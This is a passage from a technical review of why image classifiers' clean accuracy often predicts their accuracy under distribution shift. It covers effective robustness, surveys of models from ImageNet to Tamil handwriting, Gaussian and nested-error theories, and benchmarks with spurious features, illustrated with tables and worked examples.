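They illustrate the need for β with two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% on clean data and 75% on shifted data, and model B scores 90% and 76%. B is ahead on shifted data, but it loses 14 points under the shift while A loses only 5. The example comes without a baseline. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNet-V2 can serve as one:

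| Model | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Baseline β | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 68.6% | +6.4 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 79.7% | −3.7 points |

Effective robustness depends on the baseline as well as the model. If ordinary models followed a flatter line, with 74% accuracy on shifted data at 80% clean accuracy and 75% at 90%, A and B would each have an effective robustness of one point, even though their accuracy drops under the shift differ by nine points.

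High effective robustness is not enough to make a technique useful. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a model f′ with the model f from which an engineer made it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

If an engineer applied some technique to model B and got model A, effective robustness would rise by 10.1 points, but τ would be −1 point, and model A would be worse than model B on both test sets.

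Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on pictures altered to fool it, had a similar result. One of the natural shifts tests consistency in video by counting a network as correct only if it classifies both a frame and all its neighbouring frames correctly. On one of the two video collections, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the average relative robustness among ResNet-50s was −8.5 points. The training had made the networks more consistent across frames but had lowered their accuracy so much that the ordinary versions still did better on the test.

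For ordinary models, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on newly collected images well. The fitted line had an r² of 1.00 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. On single frames from two video collections, r² was 0.95 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 for YTBB-Robust. Taori and colleagues attributed the looser fit on YTBB-Robust to categories that match ImageNet's poorly, and perhaps to its small size of 2,530 images.

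The way a test set is built can make the relationship between clean and shifted accuracy nonlinear. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to the chance level of 0.5% on it, whatever their clean accuracy. Above ResNet-50's clean accuracy, each additional point of clean accuracy comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A, so a single straight line through all the models would describe neither group.

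Most of the robustness techniques helped little on the newly collected test sets. Training on more data was the main exception, but it helped unevenly. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories was 2.1 points above the ImageNet-V2 line, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below it.

Many of the techniques did work on corruptions, but corruption tests may not be a good substitute for tests on natural shifts. Taori and colleagues looked at the models that were not trained in the ordinary way and compared their effective robustness on corrupted images with that on ImageNet-V2. The correlation was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For deliberate attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some of this weakness is expected, because even the best of the accurate models are only about two points above the ImageNet-V2 line, which leaves little to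 predict. But comparisons with the other natural shifts led to similar conclusions.

Renditions are a partial exception. DeepAugment and AugMix, which artificially distort training images, together gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Techniques developed for artificially corrupted images can thus help with a change of style, even if they do almost nothing for new ordinary photographs.

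### How far the line extends

Taori and colleagues worked only with ImageNet. Miller and colleagues used more than 3,000 trained models to test whether the linear trend holds for other tasks and other kinds of classifier. Besides neural networks, they included older methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images. The table lists the pairs of datasets on which they found precise trends, with R² on probit axes.

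| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, another small-picture benchmark | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| FMoW, satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
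| YCB-Objects, rendered household objects | Changed lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras (pre-trained models) | New camera sites | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam (models trained from scratch) | New camera sites | 0.536 | 63 |

All these values except the last look high, but the differences between them matter a lot when choosing between similar models. For models whose clean scores have a tenth of the original spread, the range restriction formula gives a correlation of about 0.84 if the original R² is 0.996, but only about 0.37 if it is 0.940. Fog and brightness are both "on the line", but the line is much more useful for fog when models have close clean scores.

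Miller and colleagues also varied model size and training-algorithm settings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the images. In all three experiments, the models stayed on the same line, with an R² of 0.99. A large network stopped early and a small one trained to the end therefore have nearly the same accuracy on shifted data if their clean accuracies match. The researchers found the same on CINIC-10, fog, the satellite images and the rendered objects. For ImageNet-V2, Taori and colleagues had similarly found that cutting the training set by factors of up to 32 lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

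The table includes only shifts where clean accuracy predicted shifted accuracy well, so it overstates how reliable the relationship is in general. Miller and colleagues also report failures, including tissue slides from a new hospital and CIFAR-10 pictures with added Gaussian noise, for which R² was 0.44. They found a closer linear fit on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C for every corruption, but left the reason open. Many of the 1,060 models plotted for CIFAR-10.1 are variants of the same few designs, so they are not 1,060 independent pieces of evidence.

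### Dataset pairs without a line

In 2022, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues tested a broader sample of shifts in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They gathered 36 datasets for ten tasks, with the same labels within each task, and formed 172 pairs, each with one dataset for training and another for the shifted test. They then took nine network designs already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on the new tasks. This produced over 31,000 networks, which differed in their training settings, in the distortions applied to the training pictures and in the amount of training data, which went as low as ten pictures per category.

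The plots showed four patterns:

- **A rising line.** Networks trained on clip art and tested on sketches form the familiar line. Wenzel and colleagues found this on only some of the pairs and do not consider it typical.
- **A vertical line.** Networks trained on sketches score almost alike on new sketches but very differently on photographs.
- **A flat line near zero.** Networks trained on infographics all fail on quick line drawings, whatever their clean accuracy.
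- **No trend.** Between two particular wildlife camera sites, clean and shifted accuracy have hardly any relation.

They never saw a falling line, in which higher clean accuracy systematically went with lower shifted accuracy.

Wenzel and colleagues reject saturation as the explanation for the vertical line, although most of the clean scores in this pattern are close to 100%. If saturation were the cause, a harder clean test would spread the networks out and might reveal which ones will cope with the shift. They argue that the same designs should then do best under every shift, but the order looked largely random from one pair to the next.

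Their argument is evidence against a single hidden ranking of networks that holds for all shifts, but it doesn't settle whether a finer clean test would help on one particular pair. The published plots use linear axes, and probit axes would show whether some of the lines that look vertical are only steep.

Even so, clean accuracy was the best single predictor that Wenzel and colleagues could compute from the training dataset alone. It had a higher average rank correlation with shifted accuracy than did accuracy on corrupted pictures, resistance to attacks, or calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its actual accuracy. To test whether these other measures added information, they fitted a line from clean to shifted accuracy on each pair and correlated each measure with what the line left unexplained. Accuracy on corrupted pictures added little. Accuracy on a third dataset,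 different from both the training and the test data, predicted shifted accuracy better than clean accuracy did.

Clean and shifted error rank the designs much more similarly when averaged over the tasks than in single pairs. DeiT, a vision transformer, had the lowest average error on both clean data (10.1%) and shifted data (36.4%). DenseNet169, an older convolutional network, had the highest on both (14.5% and 44.3%). The seven designs in between came in nearly the same order on both lists. Clean accuracy still doesn't capture every difference. ViT-B and ResNet-50 both had 12.4% clean error, but their shifted errors were 38.4% and 40.6%. Clean accuracy is a good guide for choosing a design when the shift is unknown, but it can be useless for a particular shift.

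Miller et al. and Wenzel et al. disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Miller et al. trained many models from scratch, including deliberately weak ones, which gave them a wide range of clean accuracy. Wenzel et al. fine-tuned networks that were already good, often on easy tasks, and included much harsher shifts, such as from infographics to line drawings. Both differences would make a linear relationship between clean and shifted accuracy harder to see in Wenzel et al.'s results.

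### A newer and larger set of ImageNet models

Many current designs are missing from these surveys. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured nine qualities of 326 ImageNet classifiers, including recent transformers and networks first trained without labels. The nine qualities include clean accuracy, corruption robustness and out-of-domain (OOD) robustness. Corruption robustness is the retention ratio on ImageNet-C. OOD robustness is the geometric mean of the retention ratios on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and three sets of altered pictures, one reduced to edges, one reduced to silhouettes and one repainted in another style.

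Across all 326 models, accuracy and OOD robustness have a significant positive rank correlation. More generally, Hesse and colleagues found that most of the qualities other than model size and calibration improve together. Seven of the models that they discuss individually show the tendency for both kinds of robustness:

| Model | Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Corruption robustness | OOD robustness |
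|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 81% | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| ViT-B/16 (MAE) | ImageNet | 84% | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Hiera-B | ImageNet | 85% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21k | 86% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | ImageNet-21k | 87% | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| EVA02-B/14 | ImageNet-21k | 88% | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Hesse and colleagues singled out these seven models for being popular or for doing well on the nine qualities combined, so the seven are not a random sample. The second criterion favours models that are both accurate and robust.

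Dividing accuracy on shifted data by clean accuracy doesn't remove the influence of clean accuracy. On the ImageNet-V2 line of Recht and colleagues, a model with 60% clean accuracy retains 77% of it, and a model with 80% retains 86%. Both models lie on the line, so their effective robustness is zero. A positive correlation between clean accuracy and the retention ratio therefore follows from the line itself and is not evidence that more accurate models are robust beyond the trend.

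The networks in the third and fourth rows of the table differ by only one point in clean accuracy but by about 16 points on the OOD sets. Both are transformers trained only on ImageNet, first without labels and then with them. Multiplying their ratios by clean accuracy gives about 60% and 65% on corrupted pictures, and about 49% and 65% for the geometric mean over the five OOD sets. Vision-language models, which learn from captioned pictures, depart even further from the trend. CLIP-L/14 matches ResNet-50's clean accuracy of 76% but has an OOD robustness of 1.04.

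Hesse and colleagues repeated the analysis for subgroups. The overall results for convolutional networks (CNNs) alone and for transformers alone were roughly the same as for all the models together. But among CNNs, the correlations were generally much stronger for those trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with about 21,000 categories, than for those trained on ordinary ImageNet. Among transformers, the training dataset made little difference to the correlations.

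Some correlations changed sign between subgroups of models. Adversarial robustness correlated negatively with corruption and OOD robustness among CNNs but positively among transformers. The negative correlation appeared only in CNNs trained on ordinary ImageNet. Across all 326 models, there was no significant correlation. An earlier study had reported a positive one, and Hesse and colleagues obtained correlations of 0.65 and 0.69 when they restricted their own data to a similar set of models. Both findings are correct for the models studied, so a correlation from one survey can't be assumed to hold for a different set of models.

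### Surveys of close competitors

Surveys that compare models with similar clean scores are the most relevant to a buyer or researcher who has already narrowed the choice to a few good models. Ozbulak and colleagues, for example, surveyed twelve ResNet-50s trained without labels. New methods for training without labels typically beat their predecessors by about one point on ImageNet, and the researchers tested whether such gains carry over to similar datasets. They downloaded the trained networks and added a final layer to each, following the procedure in the original papers.

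How well clean ImageNet accuracy predicts a model's rank on another dataset depends on how similar that dataset is to ImageNet. Rank correlations with the ordinary ImageNet ranking, computed from the published ranks, are 0.97 for the reassessed labels (ReaL), 0.92 for ImageNet-V2, 0.77 for ImageNet-A, 0.62 for ImageNet-Sketch and 0.60 for ImageNet-R. The results on sketches follow the pattern already described for renditions. MoCo, third on clean photographs, comes first with 26.1%, while the clean leader, DINO, falls to eighth with 19.2%.

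Most of the disagreement on renditions comes from two methods, DINO and SwAV. The rank correlation is 0.60 across all twelve methods and 0.89 without these two. Dropping the worst cases after seeing the results always inflates a correlation, so 0.89 is too high an estimate for new methods. But the two exceptions matter in practice, because anyone who chose the top method in the ImageNet ranking would have picked one of them.

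In *uTHCD-C*, Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026) report a more extreme case from handwriting recognition. Their data are 90,950 images of single Tamil characters in 156 classes, written by 753 people. They fine-tuned nine ImageNet-trained networks with the same settings and tested them on ten corruptions at five severities. Nine of the corruptions follow earlier benchmarks, and the tenth thins the pen strokes. The mCE is measured relative to VGG16-BN, which therefore scores 1.00.

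| Model | Clean accuracy | mCE | Accuracy, Gaussian noise (one medium level) | Accuracy, Gaussian blur (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 97.8% | 0.75 | 97.8% | 42.0% |
| EfficientNet | 97.8% | 0.91 | 84.7% | 58.5% |
| RegNet | 97.7% | 1.25 | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Swin | 97.6% | 0.83 | 97.6% | 45.1% |
| ShuffleNet | 97.3% | 1.55 | 11.2% | 55.6% |
| MnasNet | 97.1% | 1.85 | 0.7% | 41.2% |
| VGG16-BN | 97.0% | 1.00 | 96.4% | 22.9% |
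| GoogLeNet | 96.3% | 0.98 | 94.7% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet | 95.7% | 1.10 | 94.9% | 43.8% |

All nine models score above 95% on clean images. Under medium noise, the best loses no accuracy and the worst falls to 0.7% accuracy, about what guessing among 156 classes would give. The rank correlation between clean accuracy and robustness, measured by mean corruption error (mCE), is 0.43, which is compatible with no relation given only nine models.

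Clean accuracy can't rank the top three models, because they are within 0.1 points of each other, less than the variation between repeated runs on different parts of the data. It does reliably separate ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet, which are 1.5 points apart on clean images, but their order reverses under noise, where they differ by more than 80 points. A larger clean test set could help rank the top three, but it wouldn't fix the prediction for ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet. Range restriction doesn't explain the result either, because it doesn't widen the scatter, and the scatter under noise covers almost the whole scale.

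The ranking also changes with the corruption. ShuffleNet does very poorly under noise but is second best under blur. ConvNeXt has the best mCE but scores only 61.5% at low contrast, compared with 96.8% for EfficientNet. The models differ little under stroke thinning, with scores between 93.6% and 97.0%. The large effect of noise is consistent with the poor fit that Miller and colleagues found for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10.

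In the main comparison, the same writers can appear in both the training and test data. When Preethi and colleagues tested the networks on writers absent from the training data, ConvNeXt again did best, with an mCE of 0.81, and MnasNet did worst, with 2.65. The benchmark's corruptions are all artificial, so MnasNet and ShuffleNet may not do as badly on poorly scanned documents. Preethi and colleagues tested only one script and did not identify why these two networks are so sensitive to noise.

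### Correlation and cause

A survey of trained models can help predict a similar model's accuracy on shifted data even if it doesn't show that higher clean accuracy causes higher shifted accuracy. In an invented example, five CNNs have clean accuracies of 76% to 80% and all score 50% on shifted data, while five transformers have clean accuracies of 81% to 85% and all score 60%. Across the ten models, the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy is 0.87. But an engineer who improved a CNN from 76% to 80% would gain nothing on shifted data, because shifted accuracy differs only between the two families, not within them.

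Real surveys contain this kind of confounding. In Hesse and colleagues' table of models, the three most accurate were all trained on ImageNet-21k and the other four on ordinary ImageNet, so we can't tell from the table how much of their robustness comes from the larger dataset and how much would come with higher accuracy however it was achieved. Hesse and colleagues also compared CNNs and transformers of similar size. The two groups were equally accurate on average, but the transformers were more robust to corruptions and changes of domain. Hesse and colleagues advise caution about this result because they could control less in this comparison than in their others. Wenzel and colleagues give a similar warning about their nine designs, each of which had its own pre-training recipe and sometimes its own data.

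The choice of models also limits these surveys. Public collections consist largely of networks that somebody thought worth releasing, usually because they scored well on ImageNet. Networks with poor clean accuracy and unusually good shifted accuracy may exist, but few people would publish them. Similarly, the absence of falling lines in the data of Wenzel and colleagues shows that such lines are rare among well-tuned networks on their 172 pairs, but a setting designed for the purpose could still produce one.

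The experiments in which Miller and colleagues changed one thing at a time are better evidence of cause. When they trained the same design on more pictures from the same source, clean and shifted accuracy rose together along the line. They showed this only for the changes they tried. Other changes can move networks off the line, as adversarial training did in the study by Taori and colleagues.

Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to some corruptions, such as changed brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to newly collected pictures better than robustness to others did. However, networks trained on brightened and blurred pictures showed no substantial effective robustness on the new pictures.

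## Mathematical explanations of the relation

The surveys show that clean and shifted accuracy often lie along a line, but they don't show why. The standard theory of distribution shift, which is older than the surveys, predicts no line at all. It bounds the gap between the two accuracies of a model f by a distance d between the training distribution D and the shifted distribution D′:

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′).

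One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any single event. With this choice the bound holds almost by definition, since "f answers correctly" is an event. If the distance is 0.2, a model with 90% clean accuracy may score from 70% to 100% on the shifted data, and a model with 80% may score from 60% to 100%, so the weaker model could score higher.

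Miller and colleagues observe that such a bound makes shifted accuracy predictable only if the total variation distance is small, which would make the two accuracies almost equal. On ImageNet-V2, the two accuracies are far from equal, but shifted accuracy is still predictable. Some models lose 14 points there, so the distance must be at least 0.14, and the bound allows a band at least 28 points wide around the diagonal. The measured accuracies fill only a thin strip of that band. Refined versions of the theory count only the events that a given class of models can pick out, which can narrow the band but leaves it centred on the diagonal.

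### A Gaussian model with a provable line

To derive a linear relation, Miller and colleagues assumed much more about the data. Their toy problem has two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each item x is a list of d numbers. Items of class +1 scatter around a mean μ and items of class −1 around −μ, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by the matching weight in a list w, sums the products to get w·x, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Only the direction of w affects the output, so we can set its length to 1.

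The shift rescales the mean by α and the noise by γ, and it also pushes the mean some distance β in a random direction Δ:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ,  σ′ = γσ.

Theorem 1 covers any linear classifier that somebody chose without knowledge of Δ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|probit(shifted accuracy) − (α/γ) × probit(clean accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) ÷ d).

On probit axes the classifiers therefore lie near a line with slope α/γ, and their distance from it shrinks as 1/√d.

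The proof is short. The classifier is right when y × (w·x) is positive. This quantity is normally distributed with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ, so

clean accuracy = Φ(w·μ ÷ σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The probit undoes Φ and leaves w·μ ÷ σ, the ratio of signal to noise along the classifier's direction. Putting the shifted mean and noise into the same formula gives

probit(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(clean accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (w·Δ).

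The first term gives the line. The second depends on how closely w aligns with Δ. Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the size of w·Δ is typically 1/√d, or about 0.003 when d is 100,000.

The argument applies however w was obtained. A different algorithm, a smaller training set or stopping training early gives a different w and usually a different clean accuracy, but only moves the classifier along the line. The surveys found the same behaviour in real models. The argument also gives a reason to use the probit scale beyond its good fit, because the shift rescales the probit of the accuracy.

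Miller and colleagues simulated the problem with 100,000 dimensions, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ ≈ 0.03. They varied clean accuracy by training on 30 to 100 examples and using only 50 to 3,000 of the coordinates. With these settings, a typical deviation from the line is 0.05 probit units, or about 0.9 percentage points for a classifier with 90% accuracy on shifted data. With 1,000 dimensions, the deviation would be ten times as large, and a classifier predicted to score 90% could easily score 78% or 96%. The linear classifiers matched the predicted line, as did nearest neighbours and random forests (which combine many decision trees), although the theorem doesn't cover these last two.

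In a similar setting, the later paper *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* gives guarantees that the rate at which two independently trained classifiers agree on shifted data is also linearly related to the rate at which they agree on clean data.

### Small clean differences near the ceiling

The line is straight only on probit axes. In ordinary percentages it curves, and the curve is steepest where the leading models are. With the simulation's slope of 0.7, the line gives:

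| Clean accuracy | Its probit | Times 0.7 | Predicted shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.645 | 1.151 | 87.5% |
| 97% | 1.881 | 1.317 | 90.6% |
| 99% | 2.326 | 1.628 | 94.8% |

Going from 97% to 99% on clean data brings 4.2 points on shifted data, while going from 70% to 72% brings only about 1.5. In general, for a line with slope s and no offset, one extra point of clean accuracy goes with

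s × exp(z² × (1 − s²) ÷ 2)

extra points of shifted accuracy, where z is the probit of the clean accuracy. For s = 0.7 this factor is 0.7 at 50% clean accuracy, passes 1 at about 88%, and reaches 1.7 at 97% and 2.8 at 99%.

Near the ceiling, a small difference in clean accuracy can thus correspond to a larger difference in shifted accuracy, even when the models fall exactly on the line. The same factor magnifies sampling error. A score of 97% on ModelNet40's 2,468 test objects has a margin of about ±0.7 points, which becomes ±1.2 points in the predicted shifted accuracy. Two models with statistically indistinguishable clean scores could still differ by more than a point under the shift. The magnification depends on the slope, and the simulation's slope of 0.7 was chosen rather than estimated from a real shift.

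### Assumptions that break the line

The theorem requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifiers. Miller and colleagues reran the simulation with a shift aimed against one classifier. This shift was 3% as long as the random one, but it moved the classifier 0.47 probit units below the line, over nine times the typical deviation under a random shift. A drop of that size is enough to lower a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 79%.

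Deliberate attacks on real networks work in a similar way. CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist one common attack can reach 91% accuracy on clean pictures and about 65% under the attack. Ordinary networks score between 0% and 10% under the same attack. ImageNet-A is a milder case, since its builders chose photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified.

Independence also fails if the training data contain information about the shift. In another simulation, the researchers added 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution that resembled the shifted one. Accuracy rose on shifted data and fell on clean data. For each amount of extra data, the classifiers lay close to a separate line, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this. A model above the usual line may have been trained on data similar to the shifted data.

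The remaining assumption is that the noise is equally strong in every direction. Let v be the variance of the noise along a classifier's direction w. The probit of its clean accuracy is then w·μ ÷ √v. If the shift adds plain noise with variance s² in all directions, the probit of its shifted accuracy becomes w·μ ÷ √(v + s²). The shift has multiplied the probit by

√(v ÷ (v + s²)).

If v is the same for every classifier, their probit-transformed accuracies all shrink by the same factor and stay on a line. If v varies, the classifiers that rely on low-noise directions lose the most accuracy. In an invented example with s² = 0.125, two classifiers both have 95% clean accuracy, but one has v = 0.5 and the other has v = 0.005. The first falls to 92.9% and the second to 62.7%. They would have stayed equal if the added noise had been proportional to the existing noise.

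In the corresponding simulation, classifiers trained with a strong penalty on the squares of their weights did best on shifted data. The penalty discourages classifiers from relying on faint features with little noise, because using them requires large weights. *Accuracy on the wrong line* reports that mislabelled training data, combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features, can not only weaken the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy but also make it negative.

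Miller and colleagues tested the role of covariance (how strongly the data vary in each direction, and which pixels vary together) on real pictures. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so photographs vary much more in their broad patches of light and dark than in fine grain. Plain Gaussian noise is equally strong in both. If the toy model is a fair guide, clean and noisy accuracy on CIFAR-10 should fit a line poorly for plain noise and better for noise with the same covariance as the pictures. For the same collection of models and similar noise magnitudes, R² was 0.44 with plain noise and 0.93 with matched noise.

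This is the best evidence that the Gaussian model captures something about real networks, because the model implied the result before anyone had measured it. But it is only one test on one dataset, and the result has another possible explanation. Matched noise looks like soft blotches and plain noise like fine speckle, so any theory in which networks differ mainly in their sensitivity to speckle would predict the same outcome.

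### Models that fail on the same images

Other explanations start from the models' errors instead of the shape of the data. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* gives the earliest of these, treating a test set as a mixture of easy and hard items and the shift as a change in their proportions. Suppose one model gets 90% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones right, and a better model gets 95% and 70%. On a clean test set with 20% hard items, they score 82% and 90%. On a shifted set with 40% hard items, they score 74% and 85%. The better model's lead grows from 8 points to 11 because its lead is larger on hard items, which are more common in the shifted set. If accuracy on hard items rises in a straight line with accuracy on easy ones across models, then shifted accuracy also rises in a straight line with clean accuracy.

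That line is straight on plain axes, whereas real data fit better on probit axes. Recht and colleagues fixed this by giving each image a difficulty drawn from a normal distribution and each model a single level of skill. If a model with skill k has probability Φ(k − t) of getting an image of difficulty t right, and the difficulties have mean m and standard deviation b, its accuracy is

Φ((k − m) ÷ √(1 + b²)).

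A new test set changes m and b, but the probits of both accuracies are still linear functions of k, and hence of each other. This result depends mainly on the assumption that a single number, k, describes each model. The assumption implies that the same images are hard for all models, and nobody has identified what this difficulty consists of in real images.

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, replaced this assumption with one they could check. For each pair of models, they measured how often the less accurate one is right on an image that the more accurate one gets wrong. If this never happens, the models' successes are nested, meaning that each model gets right every image that the weaker ones do. If two models had accuracies of 60% and 70% and independent errors, the weaker model alone would be right on 18% of images. Among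 66 ImageNet models, this figure was at most 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of the pairs.

Their other condition limits the shift. Any three models divide the images into eight groups, according to which models are right. Mania and Sra ignore the images that all three get right and those that all three get wrong, since these can't affect how close the three models' dots are to a line. Each of the other six groups may shrink or grow only by a limited proportion, plus a small fixed allowance. From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, the largest changes were a fall of 31% and a rise of 38%, with allowances of less than one point.

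Three nested models with clean accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% illustrate how the two conditions produce a line. The middle model gets 10% of the images right that the weakest gets wrong, and the strongest gets a further 10% right. If the shift makes both of these groups larger or smaller by the same factor, the middle model's dot stays halfway between the other two. It leaves the line only if the groups change by different factors. In the worst case under the proportional limits, one group grows to 13.8% and the other shrinks to 6.9%, which puts the middle dot 3.45 points off the line. The fixed allowances raise this to about 5.5 points.

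Neither condition is enough without the other, as these cases from Mania and Sra show:

| Models' successes | Size of shift | Clean accuracies | Shifted accuracies | Middle model's distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | Unlimited | 60%, 70%, 80% | 50%, 90%, 90% | 20 points |
| Independent | As for ImageNet-V2 | 60%, 70%, 80% | 64.6%, 57.3%, 82.6% | 16.3 points |
| Nested | As for ImageNet-V2 | 60%, 70%, 80% | Any that the limits allow | At most 5.5 points |

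Real models fall closer to the line than the theory requires. If nesting fails on up to 5% of images, the middle model can be 8.4 points off the line through its neighbours, or 4.2 points off a line drawn to pass between the dots. The probit fit to the 66 models is within about one point of every model. The guarantee is weak for CIFAR-10 because some rare groups of images become much more common in CIFAR-10.1, yet the line there is about as precise as on ImageNet-V2.

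Mania and Sra also doubt that the probit scale is special. Two straight line segments on untransformed axes fit the ImageNet-V2 data almost as well as a single line on probit axes, with an R² of 0.997 compared with 0.998.

Their account is little help in choosing between models with similar clean accuracy. Suppose two models have equal clean accuracy and disagree on 5% of the images, with each right on half of those. A shift of the size measured for ImageNet-V2 could shrink one model's half from 2.5% to 1.7% of the images and enlarge the other's to 3.5%. The models would then differ by 1.7 points, even without the fixed allowances. This difference would hardly be visible across models ranging from 21% to 83% accuracy, but it is several times the gap between neighbours at the top of a leaderboard.

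### Lines that come from the choice of benchmark

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the linear relation between clean and shifted accuracy often reflects which shifts researchers chose to test. They focus on spurious features, cues that go with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes an example, a network trained to spot collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the positive training images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the network learned to look for the tube.

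Such a network might do well at a second hospital that also X-rays its patients after treatment, but it would fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. A shifted test set therefore reveals reliance on a spurious feature only if that feature becomes misleading or weak enough. Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a test set to reveal this reliance. An earlier version of the argument, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that the non-causal correlations must reverse or have a sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio in the shifted data.

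How much is "sufficiently" becomes clearer in an invented Gaussian example. Let each item have a genuine feature and a spurious cue, equally informative in training and equally noisy, and compare three classifiers that give the cue different weights:

| Test data | Ignores the cue | Gives it half weight | Gives it full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.1% | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Cue at 80% of its strength | 84.1% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
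| Cue absent | 84.1% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Cue reversed | 84.1% | 67.3% | 50.0% |

When the cue keeps 80% of its strength, the classifiers rank in the same order as on clean data, with the one that relies most on the cue first. For this shift, higher clean accuracy does bring higher shifted accuracy. The order reverses in the last two rows. Giving the cue full weight becomes worse than ignoring it once the cue's strength falls below about 41%.

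Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a benchmark meets their conditions for testing reliance on spurious features. A benchmark with a strong line therefore fails those conditions, and they call it misspecified. Most of the leading datasets they audited are misspecified in this sense. The audit drew on DomainBed and WILDS, two collections of datasets for testing models on new domains.

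In a follow-up, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list several benchmarks with a strong linear relation between clean and shifted accuracy. In PACS, models train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and are tested on sketches. In Terra Incognita, they train on pictures from three wildlife cameras and are tested on pictures from a fourth, and the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy is 0.89. The researchers also found subsets of these test sets on which models with higher clean accuracy tend to have lower shifted accuracy.

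The conclusion applies to a particular split of the data, not to a whole dataset. Wenzel and colleagues found hardly any relation between accuracy at two wildlife camera sites, which also come from Terra Incognita.

The argument weakens one popular reading of the surveys, that spurious features seldom do harm in practice. If most shifted test sets leave spurious cues largely intact, the lines would appear whether or not networks depend on those cues. Someone who expects a shift like those in the benchmarks can still use clean accuracy to choose a model.

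I would be more careful with the advice Stanford HAI passes on from the research, to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. A good test of spurious features must lack this line, but a benchmark can lack it for other reasons. The linear fit is also poor on CIFAR-10 with plain Gaussian noise, and under the covariance explanation this has nothing to do with spurious features.

### Which shifts will produce a line

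An engineer can't use any of these theories to tell in advance whether a new shift will produce a linear relation between clean and shifted accuracy. Miller and colleagues say so about their own model and about the two earlier ones based on difficulty. Computing the slope α/γ requires knowing how the shift changes the mean and the noise, and photographs of a thousand categories don't have a mean and noise in the toy model's sense. The conditions of Mania and Sra can be measured, but only with labelled shifted data, which is already enough to plot the models' accuracies and check for a line directly.

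Fog is hard to explain by covariance. It reduces contrast and adds its own patterns, so there is no obvious reason why it should preserve the covariance of the images, yet it gives one of the most precise lines on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues say that a full theory should explain the difference between fog and plain noise, and they suggest classifying shifts by the process that generates them.

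It is also unclear why different networks fail on the same images. Mania and Sra leave open whether the cause is shared training data, similar designs or something else. They suspect that CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, lies above the ImageNet-V2 line because its errors differ from those of earlier models. If models fall on a common line because they share training data, training on different data might move them off it, but new network designs will not.

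## Experiments in which higher clean accuracy goes with lower shifted accuracy

When a shift makes a spurious feature misleading, models with higher clean accuracy should have lower shifted accuracy, but Wenzel and colleagues never saw this pattern. Other researchers have since found it by training more varied models, adding errors to the training labels, or looking at parts of a shifted test set separately.

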